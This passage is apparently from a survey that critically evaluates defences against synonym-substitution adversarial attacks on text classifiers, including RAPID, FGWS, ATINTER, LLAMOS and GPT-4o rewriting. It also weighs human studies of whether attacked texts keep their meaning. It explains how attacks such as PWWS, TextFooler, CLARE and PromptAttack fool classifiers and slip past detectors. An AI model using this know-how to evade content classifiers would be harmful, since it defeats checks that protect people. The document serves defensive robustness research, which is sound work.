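RAPID needs a classifier that can also detect attacks. To train one, Yang and Li run BAE, PWWS and TextFooler on every training text and keep all three altered versions, including those that failed to fool the classifier. They then train a single model with three outputs by minimising

L = L_c + L_d + L_a + λ‖θ‖²

L_c is the error in labelling the original texts, L_d is the error in telling altered texts from originals, and L_a is the error in labelling the altered texts. The last term in the loss keeps the model's parameters θ small. Keeping L_c and L_a separate is meant to stop the altered texts from lowering accuracy on the originals. This seems to work, since joint training lowered that accuracy by at most 0.4 points on four datasets.

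The model labels each incoming text and predicts whether someone has altered it. If the text seems clean, RAPID keeps the label. Otherwise it runs the PWWS attack on the text, replacing words with WordNet synonyms until the label changes.

In the toy example, RAPID would flag "the plot was slow but the acting was lovely", which the classifier labels negative. PWWS would then search for a word whose replacement raises the total, and changing "slow" to "leisurely" raises it from −1 to +1. This corrects the label to positive, but "lovely" remains and the review no longer criticises the plot.

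In Yang and Li's sentiment example, the attacker replaced "exploration" with "investigation". RAPID leaves "investigation" in place and puts "interesting" elsewhere in the text, which outweighs the effect of "investigation" on the classifier. Yang and Li call this "perturbation defocusing".

RAPID makes three repairs of each flagged text and keeps the label of the most typical one. If Hᵢ is the vector of features that the model computes from repair i, its score is

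sᵢ = (1/3) · Σ sim(Hᵢ, Hⱼ), over the other two repairs j

where sim is the cosine similarity, which is highest when two vectors point the same way. Suppose repairs A and B have a similarity of 0.9, A and C 0.4, and B and C 0.5. The scores are then 0.43 for A, 0.47 for B and 0.30 for C, so RAPID returns the label of B.

It isn't clear why the three repairs differ, because PWWS always picks the most damaging synonym and should produce the same text each time. Choosing among them should also matter less when there are only two labels, since every successful repair then gets the same label. Without this choice, accuracy under PWWS attack fell by 4.0 points on Yahoo! questions, which have ten labels, and by 0.02 points on Amazon reviews, which have two. It fell by 2.1 points on SST-2, which also has two, perhaps because some repairs failed and kept the old label.

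All this takes a lot of computing. At the speeds Yang and Li report, three attacks on each of the 6,920 SST-2 training reviews would take about three and a half hours. The same attacks on all 120,000 AG News training items would take nearly ten days, and they say they used only part of that dataset. Once the system is running, a clean SST-2 review takes 0.006 seconds and repairing an attacked one takes about 0.6 seconds, so many suspicious texts arriving at once could slow a service badly. The developer also has to retrain the classifier, which rules out RAPID for anyone who only rents one.

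### Four defences on the same attacks

Yang and Li compared RAPID with DISP, FGWS and RS&V, the random-synonym vote. They ran all the attacks with the TextAttack library against BERT classifiers. The table gives accuracy on the attacked test sets.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | DISP | FGWS | RS&V | RAPID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, PWWS | 32.1% | 68.2% | 71.8% | 83.8% | 92.4% |
| AG News, TextFooler | 50.5% | 70.2% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 92.1% |
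| AG News, BAE | 74.8% | 81.4% | 83.6% | 86.9% | 93.6% |
| SST-2, PWWS | 23.4% | 35.3% | 39.2% | 38.5% | 89.9% |
| SST-2, TextFooler | 16.2% | 37.2% | 41.5% | 39.7% | 89.7% |
| SST-2, BAE | 35.2% | 42.2% | 44.9% | 43.7% | 89.8% |
| Yahoo!, PWWS | 5.7% | 50.2% | 53.3% | 57.2% | 69.4% |
| Amazon, PWWS | 15.6% | 59.8% | 60.3% | 46.2% | 94.4% |

RAPID comes first in every row, but its lead varies widely. Under PWWS it beats the next-best method by 51 points on SST-2 but by only 9 on AG News. Yang and Li attribute the difference to text length, saying that the older methods work poorly on short texts. That is plausible, because a one-sentence review may depend on a single opinion word, while a news item usually contains several words that indicate its topic.

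The "no defence" column seems to describe RAPID's own classifier, which already has some protection from its training. When Yang and Li trained it without the L_a term, accuracy on SST-2 under PWWS fell from 23.4% to 10.7%.

#### Why FGWS had scored 78.2%

FGWS reached only 39.2% accuracy on SST-2 under PWWS, but Mozes and colleagues had reported 78.2% for the same dataset and attack. Part of the difference is that PWWS lowered accuracy less in their test. Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 57.4%, a loss of 37.5 points, and FGWS recovered 55% of that loss. In the later comparison, accuracy fell by about 68 points, and FGWS recovered 23% of the loss.

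If FGWS had still recovered 55% of the loss, it would have reached about 61%. So the heavier attack accounts for roughly 17 of the 39 points between the two results, and the weaker repair for the other 22.

Several things could have made the attack stronger and the repair weaker:

- Mozes and colleagues attacked RoBERTa, while Yang and Li attacked BERT.
- The earlier test used code from the inventors of PWWS, and the later one used TextAttack's version.
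- FGWS counts words in the training texts. It had 67,349 of them in the earlier test, against 6,920 in the dataset that Yang and Li describe, which makes it harder to tell a rare word from a common one.
- Mozes and colleagues tuned the frequency threshold on a similar attack that also used WordNet synonyms. Yang and Li don't give the threshold they used.

Nobody has tested these one at a time. The cause probably isn't specific to FGWS, though, because DISP recovered 36% of the loss in the earlier test and only 18% in the later one.

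The older defences may also have performed below their best. In tests by Wang, Bao and colleagues, checking the spelling and inserting a neutral adverb recovered 33% of the accuracy that BERT lost to TextFooler on SST-2. In this comparison, DISP recovered 28% and RS&V 31%. The attacks had different settings, so this doesn't prove that anything was wrong, but one would expect RS&V to beat an inserted adverb.

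### When there are only two labels

According to Yang and Li, RAPID repairs up to 99.9% of the attacked texts that it detects. On a task with two labels, this figure is very weak evidence of the repair's quality. They count only attacks that succeeded, so the classifier's label is always wrong and the other label must be right. Any search that changes the label therefore counts as a successful repair.

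A much simpler defence would skip the search and return the other label whenever the detector flags an input, and it would score 100% on the same measure. On SST-2, PWWS lowered accuracy by 68.3 points and the detector caught 94.0% of the successful attacks, so this rule would raise accuracy from 23.4% to about 87.6%. RAPID's 89.9% is slightly higher, perhaps because it also flagged some reviews that the classifier had got wrong before any attack, and the simple rule would correct those too.

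So on SST-2 and Amazon, success depends almost entirely on the detector. The search for synonyms matters more on AG News, where ruling out one label still leaves three, and on Yahoo!, where it leaves nine. RAPID found the right label for 96% to 97% of the attacks it detected on AG News and 92% to 96% on Yahoo!, which is a strong result, at least on saved attack texts.

The choice of search hardly matters on SST-2. When Yang and Li replaced PWWS with TextFooler as the repair tool, accuracy under PWWS attacks was 90.7%, and with BAE it was 87.7%. (The detection rates printed beside these results are identical to those of RS&V, which looks like a copying error.)

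### Attacks that the detector hadn't met

The comparison favours RAPID because its detector was trained on the output of PWWS, TextFooler and BAE, the three attacks in the table, while FGWS and RS&V had no such training. Yang and Li therefore also tested four attacks that the detector had not seen, including IGA, a genetic attack, and PSO, a particle-swarm attack.

| Attack | SST-2: no defence | SST-2: flagged | SST-2: RAPID | AG News: no defence | AG News: flagged | AG News: RAPID |
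|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 18.4% | 89.3% | 87.7% | 26.9% | 76.7% | 92.3% |
| PSO | 8.0% | 87.5% | 82.6% | 14.8% | 68.5% | 90.4% |
| DeepWordBug | 30.7% | 95.4% | 81.9% | 45.5% | 72.7% | 89.3% |
| CLARE | 2.6% | 62.5% | 65.3% | 8.5% | 62.8% | 64.8% |

The detector works well against three of these attacks. Against CLARE, whose substitutions fit their context best, RAPID reaches only about 65% on both datasets. Yang and Li say that the detector picks up grammar errors and misused words, and CLARE leaves fewer of these. A text that passes the detector is never repaired. If a "semantically repaired adversary" is an attacked text that reads naturally, their complaint about earlier defences therefore applies to RAPID too. They suggest adding CLARE's output to the training data, which would probably help against CLARE but not necessarily against other fluent attacks.

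They also asked ChatGPT-3.5 to write 100 attacks for each dataset. RAPID handled 74% of them correctly on SST-2 and 72% on AG News, compared with 37% and 59% for RS&V. These scores are well below RAPID's results in the main comparison, but RAPID still led on attacks not designed around a thesaurus.

Some of the figures are inconsistent. On AG News, PSO lowered accuracy by 79.5 points and the detector flagged 68.5% of the attacks. Even if RAPID repaired all of those, accuracy would rise to about 69%. Correcting all the news items that BERT had mislabelled before the attack would add at most 6 points, yet the table lists 90.4%. The result for BAE on AG News has the same problem.

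One possible explanation is that different columns come from different samples. For CLARE on SST-2, 62.50% of attacks are detected and 59.37% are repaired, which matches 20 and 19 texts out of 32. The corresponding figures for IGA match 67 and 74 out of 75. If the samples are that small, the CLARE detection rate has a standard error of almost 9 points.

All these tests were static, meaning that the attacks targeted only the classifier's label and RAPID was applied afterwards. An attacker who could query the complete system would look for adversarial texts that the detector misses, and the CLARE results suggest that there are many.

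### What a false alarm does

Most rewriters are designed to preserve the label of a clean text, but RAPID is designed to change the label of every text it flags. This makes false alarms unusually harmful, because changing a correct label makes it wrong.

In the first section, a rewriter accidentally made the classifier mislabel the clean toy review "great music, unwatchable film" by softening "unwatchable" to "poor". If RAPID flagged that review by mistake, PWWS would deliberately search for this kind of change, and the label would stay correct only if the search failed.

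Yang and Li report a false alarm rate of about 2%. At that rate, RAPID would flag about 200 of 10,000 clean SST-2 reviews, and the classifier would have labelled about 183 of these correctly. PWWS succeeded on roughly 74% of correctly labelled SST-2 reviews, so about 136 of the 183 would end up with the wrong label, while at most 17 of the 200 would be corrected.

That is a loss of 1.2 to 1.4 points, plus 0.2 points from the joint training. RAPID gains 66 points under PWWS, so the gain would offset the loss if attacks made up a little over 2% of the texts. That is a good result for a defence, though an adaptive attacker would raise that share. The loss doesn't show in the main results, which list a clean accuracy of 91.7% for RAPID on SST-2. Yang and Li give the same score elsewhere for an ordinary classifier with no detector, and the scores match on all four datasets.

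False alarms were far more common in an earlier system that also used attack techniques to repair texts. *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* describes three ways of making altered copies of a text: random synonyms, synonyms for the words that most affect the disagreement between two classifiers, and round trips through one or more pivot languages. The system repaired about 80% of the attacked texts, but its detector wrongly flagged 17% to 39% of the clean ones.

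This detector can flag a text even when its two classifiers agree on a label, and the program then rules out that label before it starts the repair. Comparing the labels alone flagged about 8% to 12% of clean texts on average, while the full detector flagged 21% to 26%. So for roughly one clean text in seven or eight, the program discarded a label that both classifiers had assigned. Most of those labels were presumably right, and on a two-label task, discarding the right label left only the wrong one to return.

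### Features are not meaning

To show that RAPID repairs meaning as well as labels, Yang and Li compared 1,000 original texts with their attacked and repaired versions, using the cosine similarity of the classifier's features. RAPID's repairs were closer to the originals than the attacked texts were, but RS&V's were no closer.

Comparing texts by the classifier's own features is nearly circular, because the classifier chooses its label from those features. Texts with the same label tend to have similar features, so a repair that restores the right label will usually restore the features too, even if the meaning has changed. The comparison with RS&V is also weak because each method is scored with its own classifier. RAPID's classifier was trained to tell attacked texts from originals, which would tend to make its features differ between the two. An encoder that played no part in the classification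 would give a fairer test, and having human readers compare the texts would be better still.

In one example from the online demonstration, RAPID restored the correct label without restoring the review's meaning. The original review said that the film "shows that the idea of women's self-actualization knows few continental divides". The attack changed "shows" to "indicate", "idea" to "estimate", "knows" to "screw" and "divides" to "split". RAPID changed only "screw", replacing it with "bang". Both substitutions probably came from WordNet, which groups "know", "screw" and "bang" together as words for having sex.

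The classifier now gives the right answer, but the review makes no more sense than it did before the repair. All four of the attacker's changes still damage it, although the repair replaced one with a different wrong word. This may not matter for a service that needs only a label, but it would matter a good deal for one that shows the repaired text to a reader or passes it to another program. Yang and Li acknowledge that RAPID tends to add perturbations that may change the meaning, and warn that this could be unsafe in tasks such as machine translation.

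## Whether attacked sentences keep their meaning for human readers

Restored accuracy treats the original label as correct even after an attacker has changed the words. If the attacker turns "the food was good" into "the food was bad", a classifier that returns "negative" is right but is counted as fooled. If a defence then changes the prediction back to "positive", restored accuracy rises even though the prediction is now wrong.

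### Natural wording, meaning and label

A person judging an attacked text can ask whether it sounds natural, whether it means the same as the original, or whether it should get the same label. Automatic checks blur these questions, often by using a single similarity score to answer all three.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, mention the task of deciding whether a passage is in modern English or the English of Shakespeare's time. In this task, changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label. If the original is "Why did the king leave?", labelled modern, each version below keeps only one of the three properties.

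| Altered text | Sounds natural | Same meaning | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wherefore dost thou weep? | yes (for its period) | no | no |
| Wherefore did the king leaveth? | no | yes | no |
| Why did the king teapot? | no | no | yes |

In most tasks the label depends on the text's meaning, but an edit can change the meaning without changing the correct label. One attack in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) replaced "Congress" with "Senate" in a news item, which alters the facts but hardly the topic.

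Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, describe an attack on a review that called a film "one of the dullest movies" ever. TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest", but readers still gave the review the most negative score possible, presumably because the rest of it was so hostile.

### How the question changes the answer

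Jin and colleagues, who developed TextFooler, reported that its attacks mostly preserved meaning. They asked two judges whether 100 attacked film reviews were similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the originals. Scored as 1, 0.5 and 0, the answers averaged 0.91. People gave the attacked and original sentences the same label 92% of the time.

Morris and colleagues asked ten crowdworkers per text whether the changes preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and a genetic attack averaged 2.70. Morris and colleagues argue that people call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. That probably explains much of the gap, though the two studies also attacked different classifiers.

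In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues highlighted the changed word in a short excerpt and asked the same kind of question on a scale from 1 to 7. TextFooler's substitutions averaged 3.47, PWWS's 2.70, BERT-Attack's 2.55 and BAE's 1.85. Only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions and 3% of BAE's scored above 5 ("somewhat agree").

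They then estimated how many whole attacks were valid, counting an attack as valid only if every substitution in it was:

P(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) · qⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, and q is the share of substitutions that pass. If q is 24%, an attack that changes three words has a 1.4% chance of being valid. The estimated share of valid attacks was about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, which is the basis for the paper's claim that 96% to 99% of attacks don't preserve meaning.

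That figure is less reliable than the ratings it is based on, because the formula treats substitutions as independent. Some texts probably offer good synonyms for several words at once, so more attacks would pass than the formula predicts. Hauser and colleagues think fewer would pass, because readers are less likely to accept several changes together than each one alone. They didn't ask anyone to rate whole texts, so the direction of the error is unknown.

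### Substitutes that aren't synonyms

Attacked sentences can lose their meaning partly because many of the substituted words are not synonyms in context. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in AG News items. Only about 20% of the replacements matched the sense in which the original word was used, while 75% matched a different sense of that word. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", for example, WordNet lists "commend" under the right sense and "urge" under the wrong one. A similar error probably explains why "odoriferous" replaced "sweet" in the earlier review.

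A program guessed each word's sense, and its mistakes affect these percentages. Chiang and Lee didn't ask human readers either, so their results help explain the low ratings but don't measure them.

The checks meant to catch bad substitutes are weak too. When Chiang and Lee replaced words with antonyms, a sentence encoder rated the new sentences about as similar to the originals as when they used synonyms. Even when they replaced up to ten words with random common ones, average similarity stayed roughly above 0.80, and attacks often set the minimum similarity at about 0.85 or lower.

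### What readers thought of nine attacks

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) is the largest of these studies, with 378 participants and over 3,000 short film and business reviews. Participants saw attacked and original texts mixed together and judged each one's sentiment, its clarity and whether a computer had altered it. Later they compared attacked texts with the originals. The table shows five of the nine attacks. The last two columns are averages on a scale from 1 to 4.

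| Text | Given the original label | Thought altered | Clarity | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.8% | 21.4% | 3.44 | n/a |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 2.88 | 1.70 |

Across all nine attacks, participants gave 28% of the attacked texts a different label from the original. But they also disagreed with the label on 11% of the untouched texts. If they misjudge attacked texts at that same rate e, and the true label survives in a share v of them, the share m that gets the original label is

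m = v(1 − e) + (1 − v)e

Solving for v gives about 96% for TextFooler, 82% for PWWS and 57% for BAE and CLARE. These figures are rough because an altered text may also be harder to judge.

TextFooler's texts often look tampered with but usually still fit their original label. CLARE's look somewhat less suspicious and read more clearly, but many of them seem to express a different opinion. This makes RAPID's poor result against CLARE harder to interpret, because the new label may have been correct for some of the texts it "failed" to repair, although the two studies used different samples.

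Dyrmishi and colleagues report that participants suspected texts with grammar errors less often (44.6%) than texts without them (73.0%). This surprising result may be a coding error. Their questionnaire asked whether the text respected the rules of grammar, so a "yes" meant that it had no errors. If they read the answers the wrong way round, the two percentages should be swapped. The same mistake would also explain why CLARE had the most errors when people saw the attacked text alone and the fewest when they compared it with the original.

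Long texts keep their labels more often after an attack. On IMDb reviews, Mozes and colleagues found that 93% of successful TextFooler attacks and 82% of successful BAE attacks preserved the sentiment, compared with 55% for BAE on texts of at most 50 words.

They also told crowdworkers to write attacks by hand while preserving the meaning, and only 58% of the successful attacks kept the sentiment. Many of these handmade attacks would probably get past FGWS because their words are fairly common, but a large share aren't valid attacks.

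### What stricter checks leave

Morris and colleagues used human ratings to set tighter limits for TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of at least 0.98 between the original and altered sentences, and added a grammar checker. The table compares the two versions as attacks on BERT, with preservation of meaning rated from 1 to 5.

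| Dataset | Meaning preserved: ordinary → strict | Attack success: ordinary → strict |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 3.41 → 4.06 | 85.0% → 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 → 3.94 | 93.2% → 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 → 4.18 | 86.6% → 10.6% |

People also found the strict attack harder to spot. On the short film reviews, they correctly told real texts from altered ones 58.8% of the time, compared with 69.2% for ordinary TextFooler and 50% for guessing.

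Removing the word-similarity limit had the largest effect, raising attack success on the short reviews from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence check raised it to 28.7%, and removing the grammar checker raised it only to 11.6%.

That last result may reflect the checker's limits more than the sentences' grammar. Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 correct sentences, and the same checker found fewer than one error per sentence. They noticed that the strict attack often relies on such changes of word form. In one case, it changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and BERT's label went from negative to positive. A reader would hardly notice the difference, so the strict attack does still expose real failures in the classifier.

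Enforcing the original limit properly also makes the attack much less successful. Hauser and colleagues found that the TextFooler program they used compared each new version with the previous one, which let the text drift gradually from the original. Comparing each version with the original instead cut the attack's success rate from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp.

Newer attacks still often change a text's meaning. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) reports that human judges in a 2024 contest found that only 11% of the texts from one team's attack preserved the meaning. In one claim, "professional athlete" became "professional maid". *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that 7% of its judged samples kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Preserving meaning is hard in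 fact-checking because changing one noun can make a true claim false.

Human screening can help remove attacks that change a claim's label. For *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026), people checked 690 claims that a language model had rewritten with 23 persuasion techniques. The researchers kept only the fifteen techniques that preserved the label in more than 80% of cases. Together, these preserved it in 90% of cases.

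Language models may also be better automatic judges of meaning than sentence encoders. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a model and two people judged whether 150 pairs of texts had the same meaning. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the two people was 0.68 and 0.64, and their agreement with each other was 0.63.

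### What this does to the case for rewriting

A crude repair can look strong if most test attacks use conspicuous words, as attacks in the standard tests often do. Newer attacks can be conspicuous too. In *LBA* (2026), GPT-4o rated only 28% to 38% of the attacked film reviews as fluent, depending on the attack. But *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) found that people with experience of academic writing had trouble spotting synonym swaps in papers, even after a warning.

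Hauser and colleagues compare the same defence against looser and tighter attacks, which is rarely done. Like RS&V, their defence adds up the classifier's outputs over randomly edited copies of a text. It makes eight copies and, in each, replaces a random 40% of the words, excluding words such as "the", with words that have similar vectors.

This vote reversed about 92% of the attacks that still fooled a specially trained classifier on AG News, and 87% on Yelp, when TextFooler's sentence check was turned off. When the attack had to stay close to the original sentence, the vote reversed 79% and 72%. Both tests were static, so they show only that closer substitutions are harder to undo by chance.

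Restoring the original sentence can also cause an error if the attack changed its meaning. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) describes "obstinate" adversarial examples, in which the correct label changes but the classifier keeps its old one. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) covers ways to make them by adding negations or swapping in antonyms. A rewriter that turns "the acting was poor" back into "the acting was superb" produces the same error, because the classifier then labels the original opinion instead of the submitted one.

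The effect on a defence's score can be large. Suppose a task has two labels, the true label survives in a share v of the attacked texts, and the rewriter is equally likely to bring back the old label whether or not it is still correct. Then

real gain = measured gain × (2v − 1)

If v is 96%, as estimated for TextFooler, a measured gain of 40 points is really about 37. If v is 57%, as for CLARE and BAE, the same measured gain is really less than 6. This objection therefore only slightly weakens the gains against TextFooler on sentiment, but gains against the more fluent attacks need a human check before they can be given much weight.

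*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) provides a suitable set of attacked texts checked by human readers. Wang, Xu and colleagues ran a range of attacks on five language tasks and had five people label each candidate text. They kept a text only if at least four of the five chose its original label.

*Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) repeats an earlier claim that around 90% of the attacks were invalid or ambiguous. But automatic filters had already removed 60% to 80% of the texts, for failing to fool other models or changing too many words. Of the rest, 30% to 40% failed because people disagreed and 20% to 30% because the label had changed.

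These texts, like those that Sourati and colleagues kept, had to fool several models, so they are well suited to testing rewriters. However, Wang and colleagues tested only defences that retrain the classifier. The best raised RoBERTa's average score from 50.2% to 53.7%, compared with more than 91% on the ordinary versions of the tasks.

The published tests of DISP, FGWS, RS&V, TextShelter and RAPID include no comparable set of human-approved attacks. The closest is a test by Li, Du and colleagues on obfuscated Chinese comments that real users wrote for other people to understand, but those users disguised characters instead of replacing words with synonyms.

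## Rewriting with large language models

Most of the defences so far replace single words or send the text through a translator. A language model can instead rewrite the whole text, correcting spelling, odd synonyms and grammar together. How well this works depends a good deal on what information the model is given. With only the attacked text, it has to infer the original meaning, but if it is also given the correct label, it only has to write a sentence that fits that label.

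### ATINTER: training a model to undo attacks

Gupta and colleagues trained their rewriter, ATINTER, to reverse TextFooler's changes. It starts from T5, a language model that takes one text as input and produces another. TextFooler alters words one at a time, so an attack with k changes leaves a trail of versions x₁, x₂, …, xₖ. The rewriter D learns to turn each version back into the original x:

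D(xᵢ) = x, for every i from 1 to k

It also learns to leave unattacked texts unchanged. The training data includes the half-finished attacks because each change already makes the correct label less likely.

In use, ATINTER receives only the incoming text, with no label or task description. It still learns something about the task in training, because TextFooler changes the words that matter most to a particular classifier.

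Gupta and colleagues used BERT as the classifier and ran five attacks on the complete system, so the attacks were adaptive. They define accuracy under attack as 100% minus the attack's success rate.

| Attack | SST-2: no defence | SST-2: ATINTER | AG News: no defence | AG News: ATINTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 92.0% | 94.9% | 94.7% |
| TextFooler | 4.8% | 24.0% | 18.2% | 73.0% |
| TextBugger | 31.3% | 40.5% | 47.7% | 63.9% |
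| BAE | 33.9% | 34.2% | 84.8% | 87.3% |
| PWWS | 13.4% | 22.9% | 43.2% | 63.9% |
| DeepWordBug | 18.6% | 25.3% | 38.9% | 49.7% |

On AG News, the accuracy ATINTER gains on attacked texts offsets what it loses on clean ones when only 0.4% of the texts are TextFooler attacks. On SST-2, TextFooler still succeeds against ATINTER 76% of the time. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a rewriter is hard to attack because the attacker can't see the rewriter's output scores, but TextFooler needs only the classifier's score.

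ATINTER hardly helps against BAE on SST-2. Gupta and colleagues think this is because BAE finds its substitutes differently from TextFooler. The human ratings in the previous section suggest another reason. BAE often changes the opinion a review expresses, and a rewriter can't reliably recover the original opinion from the new text.

ATINTER transfers well between classifiers but less well between tasks. The version trained on SST-2 with BERT raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 5.0% to 25.1%. On AG News, the same version raised BERT's accuracy from 18.2% to 30.8%, while ATINTER trained on news reached 73.0%. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, it raised accuracy only from 1.1% to 2.8%.

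Larger rewriters defended the classifier better. Averaged over the five attacks on SST-2, accuracy was 20.4% with no defence, 21.9% with a T5 of 60 million parameters, 29.4% with 220 million (the version in the table) and 45.9% with 3 billion. Accuracy on clean text stayed at about 92% throughout.

### A prompt that contains the answer

In *Adversarial Text Purification*, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) prompted a much larger model, GPT-3.5, instead of training it. According to their abstract, this improved accuracy under attack by over 65% on average.

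The main prompt asks GPT-3.5 to act as a teacher grading a quiz. The prompt includes the attacked sentence, the classifier's wrong label and the correct label, then asks for a sentence with the same meaning that the classifier will label correctly. A real service doesn't have the correct label, since it uses the classifier to find it.

Moraffah and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of their prompt on AG News, against TextFooler with 50 candidates per word. Accuracy was 19.4% with no defence, 81.3% with the full prompt, 78.0% when the prompt left out the instruction to match the correct label, and 52.7% when it only asked for a paraphrase.

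They take the 78.0% as evidence that the method works when the correct label is unknown. But they describe removing an instruction, and it isn't clear whether they also removed the correct label. The prompt presumably still said that the classifier's label was wrong, which a service can't know either. The 52.7% is therefore the best guide to what this rewriter could do in practice.

The headline gain also looks too high. The eight gains in Moraffah and colleagues' main table average about 61 percentage points, and the average exceeds 65 only without the attacks that used the shorter candidate list. The undefended accuracies come from the mask-and-refill tests by Li, Song and Qiu, and there is no undefended RoBERTa figure to compare with the RoBERTa results. Li, Song and Qiu also let the attacker query their defence, whereas Moraffah and colleagues appear to have rewritten saved attack texts,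 so the two defences weren't tested under the same conditions.

### LLAMOS: the task but not the label

Lin, Tanaka and Zhao (2024), in *Large Language Model Sentinel*, describe a more realistic rewriter called LLAMOS. Its prompt includes a description of the classification task and a warning that someone may have attacked the text, but not the classifier's label or the correct one. The model's instructions are to leave natural text alone and otherwise to change as few characters as possible.

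The classifier in these tests is a language model, either GPT-3.5 or Llama 2. The attack, PromptAttack, prompts a language model to make small edits such as typos, synonyms, extra symbols and paraphrases. With GPT-3.5 as the classifier on SST-2, LLAMOS cut the attack's success rate from 56.0% to 23.8%. Against a stronger version of the attack that included worked examples, it cut the rate from 75.2% to 48.9%.

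In one case, the attacker added a sad face to "a fast, funny, highly enjoyable movie", which changed the label to negative. LLAMOS left the face in, so the label stayed wrong. When Lin and colleagues described this kind of attack in the prompt, LLAMOS removed the face, and accuracy against such added characters rose from 89.1% to 97.7%. This fix works only after someone has noticed the attack. It also assumes the face isn't part of the message, though a reader might well think it is.

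Another attack inserted "not" to produce "it's not a charming and often affecting journey". LLAMOS kept the word and the classifier returned negative. Both outputs were correct, because the submitted text is negative. Lin and colleagues nevertheless count this as a failure, explaining that the rewriter has no access to the original label.

They also let an attacking model edit the repaired texts again. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 56.3%, rose to 84.4% after another repair, and kept falling and rising for five rounds. This is weaker than a proper adaptive test, because the attacking model didn't select edits that would survive the next repair. Some of its edits also changed the meaning of the text, such as replacing "appreciate" with "depreciate".

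### Paraphrase, summary and back-translation compared

In *Reformulation is All You Need*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of rewriting a text with GPT-4o. Each has its own prompt:

- **Paraphrasing** rewords the sentence in a neutral, standard style and must not add or omit information.
- **Summarising** keeps the main idea and critical details, drops whatever seems redundant, and also uses a neutral tone.
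- **Back-translation** asks GPT-4o to translate the sentence into another language and back in a single step, without naming the language.

A fourth version classifies all three rewrites and takes a vote, with the summary deciding ties. None of the prompts mentions the task or any label, so GPT-4o gets no more information than GPT-3.5 did with the plain paraphrase prompt:

| Rewriter | Knows the task | Knows the classifier's label | Knows the correct label |
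|---|---|---|---|
| ATINTER | only through training | no | no |
| GPT-3.5, full prompt (Moraffah and colleagues) | yes | yes | yes |
| GPT-3.5, paraphrase prompt (Moraffah and colleagues) | no | no | no |
| LLAMOS | yes | no | no |
| GPT-4o, all three prompts (*Reformulation is All You Need*) | no | no | no |

The paper shows separate results for the three methods only in bar charts. With RoBERTa on AG News, each method brought accuracy on attacked texts back to over 75%. Across the datasets and classifiers, summarising removed the attacker's changes best, but it did not always preserve accuracy on unattacked texts as well as the other two methods.

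Exact figures are available for the vote. The last column gives results for three small GPT-2 models trained to imitate GPT-4o's rewrites of 10,000 sentences. This lets a service run the models on its own computers. The classifier is BERT for SST-2 and RoBERTa for AG News.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | ATINTER | GPT-4o vote | GPT-2 vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, none | 91.7% | 91.0% | 92.1% | 88.8% |
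| SST-2, DeepWordBug | 15.5% | 26.4% | 89.5% | 85.9% |
| SST-2, PWWS | 12.3% | 24.9% | 82.0% | 76.5% |
| SST-2, TextBugger | 27.4% | 41.9% | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| SST-2, TextFooler | 4.7% | 24.2% | 79.1% | 74.0% |
| AG News, none | 94.6% | 93.9% | 92.4% | 88.8% |
| AG News, DeepWordBug | 32.9% | 43.7% | 87.4% | 78.3% |
| AG News, PWWS | 41.5% | 63.5% | 90.3% | 86.3% |
| AG News, TextBugger | 43.0% | 65.0% | 88.1% | 84.1% |
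| AG News, TextFooler | 17.3% | 74.4% | 86.3% | 82.0% |

#### Why summaries remove more

The paper doesn't explain why summarising works best. It may be because only the summarising prompt allows GPT-4o to leave things out, and an attacker's word can't mislead the classifier if it is no longer in the text.

In the toy review that survived round-trip translation, an attacker had changed "a leisurely film with great music" to "a slow film with great music". A paraphrase has to keep the point about pace, so it will probably use "slow" too. A summary might reduce the review to "the film has great music", which scores +2 and restores the positive label.

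The same freedom can damage a clean text. "The plot was slow but the acting was superb" scores +1. A short, neutral summary might be "slow plot, good acting", which scores −2 because the toy classifier has no score for "good". The summary is accurate, but it has lost "superb", the word that made the original score positive. Real classifiers are less crude, but the label they give a mixed review can still depend on how strongly the review makes each point.

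#### The cost on clean texts

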